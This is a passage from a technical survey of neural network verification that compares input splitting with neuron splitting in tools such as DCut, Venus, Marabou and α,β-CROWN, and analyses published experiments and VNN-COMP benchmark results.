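| smallest upright box, x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [-1, 1] | [0, 2] | linear programs over the inputs |
| original square with Beta-CROWN's multipliers | [0, 2] | a few steps of gradient ascent |

The slanted box corrects the lower bound but loosens the upper one, so DCut also needs the pass in the original coordinates. Together the two passes give [0, 2]. LayerSAR gets the same bounds from the upright box alone. The one-input-at-a-time rule from the previous section would not find that box, because neither z1 ≥ 0 nor z2 ≥ 0 narrows any input by itself. Solving a linear program with both conditions together shows that x1 can't be negative.

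Bounding over a box needs no solver, whereas bounding over a general polytope requires solving linear programs. This is practical with five inputs. LayerSAR processed about 6,200 ACAS Xu subproblems a second, including the time spent on linear programs. With hundreds of inputs, linear programs are much less attractive, and the verifier can instead keep its box and use multipliers to account for the slanted conditions.

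Hjort and Rezine compared DCut only with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. DCut analysed fewer subproblems on 94 per cent of the problems, but it was faster on only 12 per cent. On one problem for property 3, DCut completed its proof with 64 verified subproblems, while ReluVal had 33,000. On one problem for property 1, DCut had 17,532 and ReluVal had 621,592. Still, 91 per cent of runs finished in under ten seconds.

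DCut's search trees had a lower average depth than ReluVal's on 46 per cent of the problems overall, including 87 per cent of those for property 3 but only 23 per cent of those for property 1. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the average depth as lower. Depth is also an awkward measure for comparing the two, because DCut can create three parts per cut and ReluVal creates two.

It's hard to tell how much of the reduction in subproblems comes from the slanted cuts, because DCut also uses Neurify's tighter relaxation and keeps neuron ranges from earlier passes. Hjort and Rezine don't say whether they gave ReluVal the same relaxation. Comparing DCut with a version restricted to cuts along single inputs would isolate the effect of the slanted cuts. Hjort and Rezine suspect that slanted cuts help most when a property depends on a strong correlation between some of the inputs, which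 is plausible but untested.

### Which boundary to cut first

If slanted cuts take a lot of computation, choosing them well matters more. In *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2025), Anderson, Ma and colleagues look for the best choice mathematically. (This is a different Anderson from the one who worked on Charon.) Most of their results are for networks with one hidden layer.

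They first prove that cutting the input space along every neuron's boundary removes all the error of the triangle relaxation. This is the argument that shows neuron splitting is complete, restated in terms of a partition of the inputs.

A verifier that can make only a few cuts must choose which boundaries to use. Anderson and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of a given size from the first layer is NP-hard, and their result also covers deeper networks. Finding the best single neuron is not hard in this sense, although they describe the result as showing that it is. A verifier can solve the two linear programs for each neuron in turn and keep the best result. This is slow, but the number of linear programs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The difficulty comes from choosing several neurons together, because their benefits can depend on each other, as they did in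 the example.

Because the exact problem is hard, Anderson and colleagues minimise an upper limit on the relaxation error instead. Suppose neuron i has range [l, u], weights w and coefficient c in the output to be maximised, and let D be the diameter of the input region. For a positive c, their theorem recommends the neuron with the lowest value of

c · l/(u - l) · (u - min{‖w‖·D, u}).

A neuron with a negative c gets a score of zero. For a box, if D is the length of the longest side, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

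If the ranges are exact, as the paper assumes, this formula gives every unstable neuron a score of zero, so it can't rank them. The width u - l is never more than ‖w‖·D. An unstable neuron has a negative l, so u is smaller than that width. The minimum is therefore always u, which makes the last factor zero. In the two-neuron example, ‖w‖·D is 4 and u is 2, and both neurons score zero.

In their experiments, Anderson and colleagues use a simpler score, c·u·l/(u - l), and justify it by saying that D tends to be small. A small D can't make ‖w‖·D small compared with u, for the reason just given. The simpler score is still sensible because, apart from its sign, it is the largest gap of the neuron's triangle times the neuron's weight in the output. It therefore picks the neuron whose relaxation could loosen the output bound the most. The support for this score comes from experiments, and the theorem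 adds little to it.

Those experiments compare the new score with filtered smart branching, the neuron-scoring rule that α,β-CROWN used when it won the 2021 to 2023 competitions. On networks with one hidden layer, verification with the new score certified up to about 10 percentage points more inputs for a breast-cancer classifier and about 20 points more on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each network was tested on 15 inputs, so a 20-point difference is three inputs.

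The published search procedure is also flawed, because after each cut it continues only into the half with the worse bound and can report success while the other half is still unproved. The percentages are therefore a better measure of how fast the bounds tighten than of how many proofs were completed. On deeper networks, where the score is a heuristic, the two rules performed about equally well. Both rules cut along neuron boundaries, so the results don't compare slanted cuts with upright ones.

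### Semidefinite relaxations and upright cuts

Anderson and colleagues derive a different kind of cut for semidefinite relaxations. A semidefinite relaxation puts the inputs, the neuron outputs and all their pairwise products into one matrix. For an actual input, this matrix has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of a single row. The relaxation drops this requirement so that standard solvers can handle the problem. In Anderson and colleagues' tests, its bounds were always tighter than those from linear programming, but the running time rose quickly with network size.

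Their version limits only the inputs, not the pre-activations, so upright cuts are the natural ones to study. They show that a measure of how far the matrix is from rank one is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared input widths. If a verifier cuts one given input into several parts, this bound is smallest when the parts are equal, which for two parts means the usual cut at the midpoint. The proof covers only cuts along one input, and whether a slanted cut would do better is an open problem.

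They choose which input to cut using another error limit, derived for one hidden layer with each neuron's absolute weights scaled to sum to 1. After some simplification, this limit favours the input that can take the largest absolute value, however narrow its range. An input in [10, 10.1] would come before one in [-5, 5], even though cutting it lowers the limit in only one half and by very little. The rank measure favours the second input, because halving that input's range would reduce its limit from about 25 to about 6.3.

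Upright cuts also become less effective as inputs are added. If all n inputs have the same width, halving one of them lowers the limit on the rank measure by a fraction of 3/(4n), which is 15 per cent for 5 inputs and 0.75 per cent for 100. Anderson and colleagues tested a single cut on random networks with 5 to 100 inputs. The gain for the semidefinite relaxation shrank as the number of inputs grew, while a cut along a neuron's boundary kept improving the linear-programming bound by 5 to 10 per cent.

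## Splitting the inputs first and the neurons afterwards

Cutting along a neuron's boundary splits the inputs and the neuron at once, but the resulting regions aren't boxes. A simpler way to combine the two splits is to use them in stages. The verifier first cuts the input box into smaller boxes, then passes each one to a solver that splits only neurons. This way, it splits inputs while the box is wide and many neurons are unstable, and splits neurons once the boxes are small and few neurons are unstable.

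The verifier needs a rule for when a box is easy enough to hand to the solver. It can stop cutting once a large enough share of the neurons is stable, or it can give the solver a time limit and cut only the boxes that exceed it. The simplest rule fixes the number of boxes in advance, usually to match the number of processor cores. Venus, a verifier from Imperial College London, uses the share of stable neurons. Marabou combines a fixed number of starting pieces with a time limit.

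### Venus: cutting until enough neurons are stable

In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) base the first stage of Venus on the stability ratio, the share of the network's neurons that are stable in a given box. To choose a cut, Venus halves the box along each input in turn, computes the ratio in both halves, and picks the input whose halves have the highest average ratio. Each cut therefore requires bounding ten boxes on ACAS Xu and 1,568 on MNIST.

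Venus then decides whether the cut is worth making. Each box gets the score

(r - r0) / d^(1/m),

where r is its stability ratio, r0 is the ratio of the original box, d is its depth in the search (1 for the original box), and m is a parameter that the user sets. Venus makes the cut only if the average score of the two halves is higher than the score of the box. The divisor penalises depth, so the gain r - r0 has to keep growing. Going from depth 2 to depth 3, it must grow by about 2 per cent with m = 20, the ACAS Xu setting, and by 11 per cent with m = 4, the setting for images.

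Venus stops splitting a box once its stability ratio passes 0.7 on ACAS Xu or 0.4 on images. At that point, an ACAS Xu box can still have up to 89 unstable neurons, and a box for the paper's MNIST network, which has 1,024 ReLUs, can have up to 614.

The score counts only neurons that become stable, so it doesn't measure other benefits of a cut. In the two-neuron example, halving either input leaves both neurons unstable in both halves, so the ratio stays at 0 and Venus would start splitting neurons without cutting the square. Yet two cuts of x1 were enough to prove that y stays below 2.5, because they shrank the triangles. The score also accounts for only the next cut, and in this example no neuron becomes stable until both inputs have been halved.

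The published rule can also keep cutting forever. For example, suppose a network has one input x in [0, 1] and one ReLU with pre-activation x - 1/3. Each cut leaves the neuron stable in one half and unstable in the half that contains 1/3. The unstable half has a score of 0, and cutting it always produces a stable half with a positive score, so Venus would cut it again. The cut-off doesn't prevent this because the unstable half's ratio stays at 0. A limit on depth would, and rounding would eventually stop the cuts anyway.

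### The integer solver that takes over

The second stage of Venus turns each box into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that is 1 in the active phase and 0 in the inactive phase. With pre-activation z in [l, u], the neuron's output x must satisfy

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ u·δ, x ≤ z - l·(1 - δ).

The solver, the commercial program Gurobi, first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, so the constraints describe exactly the triangle relaxation. If the result is inconclusive, the solver picks a neuron and tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, which is a neuron split.

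Venus helps the solver by looking for dependencies, where one neuron's phase forces another's. Suppose a second-layer neuron subtracts the output of neuron B from the output of neuron A. If B is inactive, the result can't be negative, so the second-layer neuron is active. Venus adds the constraint that the δ variables of B and the second-layer neuron sum to at least 1. One such dependency rules out a quarter of all phase combinations. Venus searches for dependencies during the solver's run, since more of them appear once some phases are fixed. The search takes time, and Botoeva and colleagues got the best results by running it at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities.

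### What the input cuts contributed

The table shows results for several versions of Venus on 100 MNIST images, with a limit of one hour per image. "Tighter relaxation" refers to extra inequalities that Venus adds to the integer program. Each timeout counts as an hour in the total, and the averages cover only the images that every version solved.

| Version | Images solved | Total time (s) | Average time (s) |
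|---|---|---|---|
| Basic integer program | 98 | 13,555 | 38.2 |
| Basic, with input splits | 98 | 11,410 | 42.6 |
| Tighter relaxation | 100 | 6,778 | 36.0 |
| Tighter relaxation, with input splits | 100 | 8,278 | 36.8 |
| Dependencies | 98 | 9,729 | 25.8 |
| All of these | 100 | 5,953 | 26.5 |

Input splitting lowered the total time of the basic version, but the paper's figures imply that the whole saving came from one image. On the 97 images that every version solved, it made the basic version 12 per cent slower. It also raised the total time of the version with the tighter relaxation. Botoeva and colleagues conclude that input splitting isn't effective when there are many inputs, and these numbers support that conclusion.

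On ACAS Xu, they credit input splitting with much of the gain. Venus solved 170 of 172 problems with its dependency search turned off, while NSVerify, which uses integer programming without input splits, solved 6. This gap doesn't show how much input splitting helped, because Venus also has other improvements and the paper has no ACAS Xu results for Venus without input splits. NSVerify also reached its 24-hour limit for the whole set, and if each failure took the full hour, it attempted only about 30 problems. Neurify solved 167 problems and took less than half as long as Venus on the problems that both of them and Marabou solved.

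A later version of Venus instead uses the dependencies themselves to create subproblems with fewer integer variables, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

### Marabou: cutting when the solver runs out of time

Marabou's split-and-conquer mode measures difficulty by running the solver, so it doesn't need an estimate. Wu and colleagues adapted the approach from cube-and-conquer, which divides hard logic problems into pieces for a separate solver. The procedure has four parameters.

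1. Divide the problem into N0 pieces and put them in a queue, each with a time limit of T0.
2. Run the neuron-splitting solver on the next piece.
3. If it finds a counterexample, stop. If it proves that the piece has none, drop the piece.
4. If it runs out of time, divide the piece into N new ones, multiply the time limit by F, and put them in the queue.
5. When the queue is empty, the property holds.

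The growth factor F prevents the endless cutting that is possible in Venus. A complete solver can finish any piece of a given network within some fixed, possibly very large, amount of time. If F is more than 1, the time limit eventually exceeds that amount, and the neuron splits can finish. With a constant limit, the solver could time out on a hard corner of the box after every cut.

For example, suppose there are four starting pieces, a limit of 5 seconds, a growth factor of 1.5, and four new pieces after each timeout. The last three numbers are the defaults in Marabou's Python interface. Suppose also that the network has five inputs, so Marabou makes each set of four pieces with input cuts, and that one piece in each of the first three rounds is hard, while the solver needs 2 seconds for every other piece.

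| Round | Pieces | Time limit for each (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 quarters of the box | 5 | 3 solved, 1 timeout |
| 2 | 4 quarters of the hard piece | 7.5 | 3 solved, 1 timeout |
| 3 | 4 quarters of the hard piece | 11.25 | 3 solved, 1 timeout |
| 4 | 4 quarters of the hard piece | 16.875 | 4 solved |

Each piece in the last round has 1/256 of the original volume. The solver spends 26 seconds on the 13 pieces it solves and 23.75 seconds on the three timeouts. With four cores, the whole run takes 25.75 seconds, and three of the cores are idle for most of that time.

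Wu and colleagues prove that when a property holds and N is no larger than N0, less than 1/N of the solver's runs time out, because each timeout creates N further runs. In the example, 3 of 16 runs time out, which is below the bound of a quarter. But the bound applies only to the share of runs, and these three take up 48 per cent of the solver's time. The time limit also matters. If the solver had needed 6 seconds for the hard quarter in the first round, a limit of 5 seconds would have stopped it one second too early, and a slightly longer one would have avoided the other three rounds.

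### Dividing by inputs or by neurons

Marabou can also make the pieces by fixing neuron phases, in which case both stages split neurons. In the eight-core comparison by Wu and colleagues described earlier, input cuts did slightly better on ACAS Xu, and neuron splits did clearly better on the image networks. Both methods found the same 45 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, so input cuts were ahead there by five proofs.

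When dividing by neurons, Marabou chooses a split that should make the two cases about equally hard. Two cases that take 150 and 160 seconds need about as much computing as two that take 10 and 300, but on two cores the first pair finishes in 160 seconds and the second in 300. To find a balanced split, Marabou picks the neuron whose range [l, u] is most nearly centred on zero among the first 5 per cent of unstable neurons, counting from the earliest layers.

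The undivided solver had one core and the divided versions had eight, so some of the gain on ACAS Xu comes from the extra hardware, and the results don't show that the staged design itself is faster. Neurify, also on eight cores, proved 133 of the ACAS Xu properties in 1,438 seconds, while Marabou with input cuts proved 130 in 48,954 seconds. Wu and colleagues describe Neurify as splitting the input region on ACAS Xu and using a solver for unstable neurons on other networks. This makes it less likely that neuron splits caused Neurify's earlier speed-up on ACAS Xu. It also suggests that on networks this small, fast bounds and many input cuts can do better than a slower neuron-splitting solver working on fewer pieces.

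The staged design makes good use of many processors because the pieces are independent. Wu and colleagues ran the input-splitting version on five of the hardest ACAS Xu properties, using a cloud service with up to 1,000 workers, and the runtime fell steadily until there were more than a hundred workers.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer version of the tool, which still offers split-and-conquer. In this mode, Marabou by default splits inputs only if the network has at most ten of them, and otherwise splits on neuron phases. It also has a portfolio mode, in which every core works on the whole problem with a different random seed. Marabou's instructions recommend the portfolio for fewer than about 30 threads and suggest split-and-conquer for larger machines. The tool's default is a single thread with no splitting, so users have to request the combination of input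 and neuron splitting. The Marabou team used split-and-conquer in the 2024 competition, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

### Returning to input cuts

Venus never switches back from neuron splitting to input splitting. Once it passes a box to its integer solver, the solver branches on neurons until it finishes or runs out of time, even if another input split would help more. Input splits can become more useful after a neuron split. In an earlier example, with x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [-1, 1], assuming the first neuron was inactive halved the range of x2. A verifier that could switch back could split this smaller box again.

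The timing of the switch also depends on settings that people choose by hand. Venus needs different cut-offs and depth penalties for ACAS Xu and for images, and Wu and colleagues chose Marabou's parameters by trying combinations on a small subset of their test problems. A new network may need other values. *Learning to Split* criticises verifiers for keeping one splitting rule throughout a run, since the best rule is hard to know in advance and may change during the search. Its own method still switches at a fixed point, using a standard rule for the first three splits and a learned rule for the rest. In *Cubing for Tuning*, Wu, Barrett and Narodytska propose a more flexible approach for automated reasoning in general, which divides a problem into pieces and uses them to tune the solver's strategy for that problem.

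Marabou returns to input cuts only after a timeout. It then cuts the whole box, and by default the solver starts again on each part without the neuron splits it has already made. Elsaleh and colleagues' version of Marabou keeps some of this work by recording conflicts, which are combinations of phases that the solver has ruled out. A combination that is impossible in a box is also impossible in every part of it, so Marabou can reuse the conflicts in the smaller boxes. A logic solver uses them to discard cases and work out further phases.

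They tested this on 491 problems from a spacecraft docking system, with an initial time limit of 5 seconds and a growth factor of 1.5, and halved the widest input after each timeout. Inheriting conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds and raised the number of problems solved from 489 to all 491. The inherited conflicts discarded a case or fixed a phase only 1.7 times per problem on average, so a few of these steps presumably saved a lot of searching.

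Branch and bound doesn't require separate stages. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that a verifier can use either kind of split at each step. CORA does this by scoring both kinds. CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues' verifier for neural controllers and the systems they steer, also allows both in one search. Each subproblem stores an input box, limits on the system's later states, and the ranges of the neurons already split, so CLIPPER can split the box after splitting a neuron and keep the results of both splits.

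## Choosing one kind of split for the whole run: the rules in competition verifiers

CORA and CLIPPER can mix input and neuron splits in one search, but many competition verifiers choose one kind before the run starts and use it throughout. They usually split inputs when the network has few inputs, and neurons when it has many inputs. This rule takes no computing time and often works, but the early experiments behind it support it less firmly than its wide use suggests. The number of inputs is also only a rough proxy for what determines which kind of split works better.

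### The early experiments

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues compared the two kinds of split inside the same branch-and-bound program. Their input-splitting version, BaB, halves the longest side of the input box. Their neuron-splitting version, reluBaB, splits an unstable neuron from the earliest layer that still has one. Both use linear programs on the triangle relaxation and recompute the range of every neuron after each split. A third version, BaBSB, also splits inputs, but it estimates the effect of cutting each one and picks the most promising. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues added BaBSR, which ranks neurons by a similar estimate.

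Each run had one processor core and, on most tests, two hours. The table summarises the results.

| Test | Inputs | Problems | Input splits | Neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 6 | 500 | fast | reluBaB much slower |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 188 | BaBSB solved 185 within an hour | reluBaB close to BaB |
| MNIST, easy problems, 100-second limit | 784 | part of 2,200 | BaBSB solved some | BaBSR did best, reluBaB solved none |
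| TwinStream | 5, 10 or 25 | 81 | BaB and BaBSB did worst | better than input splits |

On ACAS Xu, Reluplex solved 149 of the 188 problems in two hours, so BaBSB was a large advance. Both papers conclude that the kind of split contributed little to it. They give no exact shares of problems solved for BaB and reluBaB, but the two lie close together on a graph. Choosing the cut well mattered more. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. Recomputing the neurons' ranges also mattered, since reluBaB did far better than Planet, an earlier verifier that uses the same relaxation and kind of split but computes the ranges only once.

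Bunel and colleagues saw an indirect benefit of input splitting in 2017. After an input split, each subproblem's input region is still a box, so a fast bounding method from research on robust training can estimate the effect of every possible split, which made BaBSB possible. This became a much weaker argument for input splitting in 2020, when BaBSR adapted the same method to neuron splits.

On MNIST the order reversed. To save time, Bunel and colleagues first screened the methods on problems that an integer-programming baseline could solve within 100 seconds. BaBSB solved some of them but fell well behind the baseline. Only BaBSR and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, kept up with it. On the full sets, with an hour per problem, BaBSR did best overall, although the baseline slightly overtook it on the hardest problems for the smaller of the two networks. The baseline and ERAN both use integer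 programs that branch on neuron phases, so every method that did well with 784 inputs was splitting neurons.

But neuron splitting alone was not enough. Neurify, Reluplex, Planet and reluBaB all split neurons, and they solved none of the easy problems, while BaBSB solved some. Unlike reluBaB, BaBSR ranks the neurons and updates their ranges with fast, loose bounds instead of linear programs. On the larger MNIST network, which has 4,804 ReLUs, one linear program takes more than two seconds, so methods that solve many of them for each subproblem, including BaBSB, make little progress. The MNIST result therefore compares a slow input-splitting method with a fast neuron-splitting one. The test did not include a fast input-splitting method.

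Input splits have their clearest advantage on the vehicle-collision problems. The network there has only two hidden layers, and BaB and reluBaB differ mainly in how they split. All these results come from single-core programs that called a linear-programming solver for every subproblem, so the running times have little relevance to current tools.

### A low-dimensional test where input splits did worst

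TwinStream is the documented case where the usual rule leads to a bad choice of split. Bunel and colleagues built each of its networks from two identical copies of a smaller random network. Both copies receive the same inputs, and the last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant, the margin. The true output therefore equals the margin at every input, and the property to verify is that the output is positive. The set has equal numbers of networks with 5, 10 and 25 inputs, so a threshold of ten inputs would select input splits for 54 of the 81 problems.

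A network with two neurons shows what goes wrong. Let x1 and x2 range over [-1, 1], let both neurons compute z = x1 + x2, and let

y = ReLU(z) - ReLU(z) + 0.01.

The relaxation treats the neurons separately, so it can place the first at the bottom of its triangle and the second at the top, although the two are always equal. On a square of side s centred on the line z = 0, the pre-activations range over [-s, s] and the lower bound on y is 0.01 - s/2. The verifier has to keep halving the sides until s is 1/64, which leaves 128 small squares along the diagonal. With half the margin there would be 256.

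A neuron split avoids this. If the first neuron is active, then z ≥ 0, so the second is active too, and the output is exactly 0.01. The inactive case works the same way. One split completes the proof if the verifier uses the sign condition to update the second neuron's range. Otherwise the proof takes three splits and uses linear programs that include the sign conditions.

In most problems, large parts of the input box are far from any violation, and an input-splitting verifier proves them safe early. In TwinStream, every input is equally close to a violation, so any part of the box that still has unstable neurons must be split finely. The networks are artificial, and Bunel and colleagues warn that random weights may not represent real uses. But a milder version of the same structure appears whenever a property compares two runs of one network, such as the property that a larger input never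 gives a smaller output.

The neuron-splitting methods also performed differently from each other on TwinStream. The integer-programming baseline did best, and BaBSR and reluBaB did worst. BaBSR estimates the benefit of a split as if the other neurons stayed the same, which is a poor assumption when fixing one neuron also determines the state of its twin. reluBaB spent too long computing its bounds. A version that used linear programs to recompute only one layer's bounds did better than either. So even on a test that favours neuron splits, much of the performance depended on parts of the method other than the kind of split.

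### What the competition tools do

The table combines details from earlier sections with the teams' own descriptions of their tools, taken from the competition reports *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

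| Tool | What it splits | Who or what makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | inputs or neurons | its users, through a setting |
| PyRAT | inputs on small problems, neurons on larger ReLU networks | its users, who can select a mode for each benchmark |
| Marabou | in split-and-conquer mode, inputs up to ten, otherwise neurons | the program, by default |
| NeuralSAT | neurons, according to the reports | the program, without tuning |
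| nnenum | neurons | fixed by the method |
| CORA | both | the program, by a score during the run |

α,β-CROWN has separate branch-and-bound procedures for inputs and for neurons. The choice between them is an option in its configuration file, and neuron splits are the default. Zhou and colleagues set it separately for each test in their clipping experiments. The team's 2024 entry also brought better algorithms for input splits. For smaller networks the tool can also hand the problem to an integer-programming solver, which splits neurons in its own way.

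The team behind PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, describes the usual rule of input splits for "smaller networks and problems" and neuron splits for larger ReLU networks. The team gives no numerical cutoff for "smaller". The rule also depends on both network size and problem size, which can conflict, since some benchmarks have very large networks with only two inputs. When PyRAT splits inputs, it can use a heuristic called ReCIPH to choose which input to split.

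Marabou is the only one of these tools with an explicit limit. The limit is ten inputs, and it applies only to the first stage of its search. Marabou's team did not compete in 2025.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, treats each neuron's phase as a true-or-false variable and searches over these variables as a logic solver would, learning from combinations that fail. Neither report mentions input splits in its description of the tool. NeuralSAT's team stresses that it needs no parameter tuning for the competition's benchmarks. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, divides the sets it tracks only where a neuron changes phase, so it needs no rule for choosing between input and neuron splits.

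### Results on benchmarks with few inputs

The next table shows how many properties each tool proved in 2025 on benchmarks where some or all problems have few inputs. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in these seven benchmarks, so its column also gives the number of properties that hold. The table omits counterexamples because a good search can find them without splitting. A dash means Kaulen and colleagues list no result.

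| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | CORA | NeuralSAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tllverifybench | 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| cersyve (safety of controllers) | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | – |
| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 139 | 137 | 139 | 139 |
| cGAN (generated images) | 5 | 9 | 9 | – | 9 | 7 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 1 to 308 | 194 | 40 | – | 120 | 22 |
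| sat-relu (encoded logic formulas) | 2 to 100 | 50 | 9 | 50 | 50 | 9 |

The strongest evidence for input splits comes from tllverifybench. Its networks compute a combination of up to 64 linear pieces of two inputs, each in [-2, 2], and the largest have 67 million parameters, most of them zero. These networks have very many neurons to split, but halving each input five times gives only 1,024 boxes. The property compares the output with a random number, so the margin is usually large enough for bisection to work. nnenum proved only one of the 15 properties that hold. In 2024, according to Brix and colleagues, it proved two and Marabou proved 13. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that also tracks reachable sets, proved none in either year. NeuralSAT is the exception, since it proved all 15 in both years. Either it does more on these problems than search over phases, or its bounds and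 its learning from failed combinations compensate for the large number of neurons.

Another neuron-splitting tool, NeVer2, scored full marks on tllverifybench in 2024, but that result can't be correct as published. The table lists 23 proofs and nine counterexamples for NeVer2. The other leading tools found counterexamples to 17 of the 32 properties, so at most 15 can hold.

Results on ACAS Xu no longer favor either input splitting or neuron splitting. nnenum and α,β-CROWN both solved all 186 problems in 2025, and three verifiers solved them all in 2026. On linearizenn, every tool in the table proved every instance. A good verifier can evidently succeed with neuron splits alone when the network is modest in size and has four or five inputs.

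On nn4sys, the tools differ by much more than the kind of split could explain. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT can both split inputs, but α,β-CROWN proved 194 properties and PyRAT proved 40. The 2024 cGAN results are just as hard to fit to the rule. Those networks have five inputs, so Marabou would have split inputs by default, but it proved none of the eight properties that hold, while nnenum proved six. On cctsdb, a road-sign benchmark with two inputs, PyRAT solved two of 39 problems in 2024 and all 39 in 2025. The number of inputs was the same in both years, so something in the tool must have changed.

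All these comparisons are between whole tools, which also differ in their relaxations, in how they search for counterexamples and in which layer types they support. Some of the cGAN networks, for example, contain vision transformers, which alone may account for a few failures. The tools also ran on different hardware in 2025: PyRAT and nnenum had 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, while the other three tools in the table had a graphics processor and 32 virtual cores. The organisers matched the machines by price, not by speed. Running one tool twice on the same benchmark, once with each kind of split, would isolate the effect of the split, but the competition doesn't include such a test.

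Since 2024, the scores have also given no bonus for speed, so a proof in one second counts the same as one just inside the time limit. Tools don't have to supply a checkable proof when they report that a property holds. SobolBox, a 2025 entry that samples inputs and can't prove that a property holds, gave the right answer on all 32 tllverifybench problems and all 60 linearizenn problems. These networks have so few inputs that sampling is often enough to guess the answer, so full marks on such a benchmark are weak evidence of how well a verifier splits.

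### Why the number of inputs is a poor guide

Often only some of a network's inputs vary. The 2025 report has a column for the "effective" number of inputs, but even this can be far higher than the number that vary.

| Benchmark | Inputs listed | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | about 150,000 | from 1 to all 150,528 |
| collins-rul-cnn (wear of aircraft parts) | 400 to 800 | 2 to 16 in the robustness properties |
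| dist-shift (distorted digits) | 792 | apparently 8 |

The VGGNet16 problems all use the same network, but some change a single pixel and others change every pixel, so no single setting for the benchmark can suit both. In dist-shift, one network distorts an image of a digit and a second network classifies the result. The image is fixed and takes up 784 of the 792 inputs. Only the other eight, which describe the distortion, vary. With a limit of ten inputs, a rule would choose neuron splits if it counted all the inputs, but input splits if it counted only those that vary. Counting only the inputs whose lower and upper bounds differ avoids this mistake and takes almost no time.

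The way a problem is encoded can also raise the number of inputs. The metaroom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object after a tiny camera movement. The movement has one dimension, but the benchmark gives each pixel its own lower and upper limit, so the verifier receives 5,376 inputs that can all vary independently. This encoding loses the link between the pixels, so the verifier can't bisect the movement itself, the way Neurify bisects brightness. In linearizenn, by contrast, the controller works from camera images, but the benchmark places an image-generating network in front of it, so the verifier receives only four inputs: the aircraft's position and heading, and two numbers for the surroundings.

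The widths of the input ranges also matter. If one input accounts for nine tenths of the range of a first-layer neuron, halving that input's range narrows the neuron's range by 45 per cent, however many other inputs there are. A problem with one wide input and hundreds of very narrow ones therefore behaves much like a problem with a single input, so input splits may suit it well.

The better choice also depends on the number of unstable neurons. By the rough estimate given earlier, halving one of two equally important inputs settles a quarter of the unstable first-layer neurons, which is 250 neurons if 1,000 are unstable but less than one if only three are. Neuron splits may therefore be better in a narrow box, even with two inputs. The number of unstable neurons depends on the width of the box and the size of the network, and the input count doesn't reflect either.

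The competition's benchmarks can't show how much each factor matters, because those with few inputs usually also have wide input ranges. The tllverifybench boxes are wide, and cersyve covers every state that a controller could be in. The image benchmarks have thousands of inputs with narrow ranges. The main exception is cGAN, which has five inputs with small ranges. On it, nnenum completed seven of nine proofs, compared with one of 15 on tllverifybench. This fits the idea that narrow boxes suit neuron splits, but it is only weak evidence because the networks differ in many other ways.

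More inputs also make neuron splitting harder. Bunel and colleagues tested this with small networks that judge whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from between 5 and 784 summary features of the image. Running times rose with the number of features for almost every method, including those that split neurons. They tested only 27 networks across all their variations, so the trend is tentative. If both kinds of splitting slow down as inputs are added, we can't tell from a large input count alone which will slow down more.

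A better rule for a whole run would use the number of inputs that vary, the widths of their ranges and the number of unstable neurons. The first two are available before the run starts, and the third is available after the verifier has bounded the original box once.

### Tuning by hand

Teams that choose the kind of split separately for each benchmark can be criticized for fitting their tools to the competition. If they try both settings and keep the better one, the results may be a poor guide to how the tools perform on new problems.

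To prevent the most direct form of this, the organisers required teams in both 2024 and 2025 to fix their parameters before the final test sets became public. The rule has some effect on benchmarks that draw new problems each year. In safenlp, a sentence classification benchmark, 421 properties held in 2024 and 433 in 2025, so teams could not have tuned on exactly the same problems. The rule has no effect on ACAS Xu, whose properties date from 2017, or on tllverifybench, where a fixed procedure selects the networks, because anyone can run both kinds of split on those problems in advance.

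Even so, a single choice between two kinds of split leaves little room for overfitting. The choice can reflect a benchmark's two inputs and large networks, but not the answers to particular problems. Tuning is a bigger concern for settings with many possible values, such as time limits, batch sizes and the order of methods. The teams do adjust more than the split. PyRAT's team can select a different way of representing sets for each benchmark, and NNV's team describes tailoring its whole approach to the benchmark.

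Hand tuning is also not essential for a good result. NeuralSAT came second in the main track in 2025 with 1,430 points out of a possible 1,600, behind α,β-CROWN with 1,567 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,228. If its team's account is right, it used no benchmark-specific settings.

The choice of benchmarks may favour some tools more than the tuning does. Teams can propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team helped to create nn4sys, the benchmark in the table where its tool has the largest lead. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half the participants vote for it, and all benchmarks carry equal weight, which limits how much one team can gain this way. Kaulen and colleagues include reducing tool tuning among their ideas for future competitions. The current rules do more to protect the test problems than to help a user with a new network, who has no team to try both settings beforehand.

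## Scoring input splits and neuron splits on one scale

A verifier can also choose between input splits and neuron splits at every step, without a rule based on the number of inputs. To do this, it must score every available split by its predicted bound gain, using the same scale for inputs and neurons. Otherwise it will too often choose the kind of split whose scores are inflated relative to the other's.

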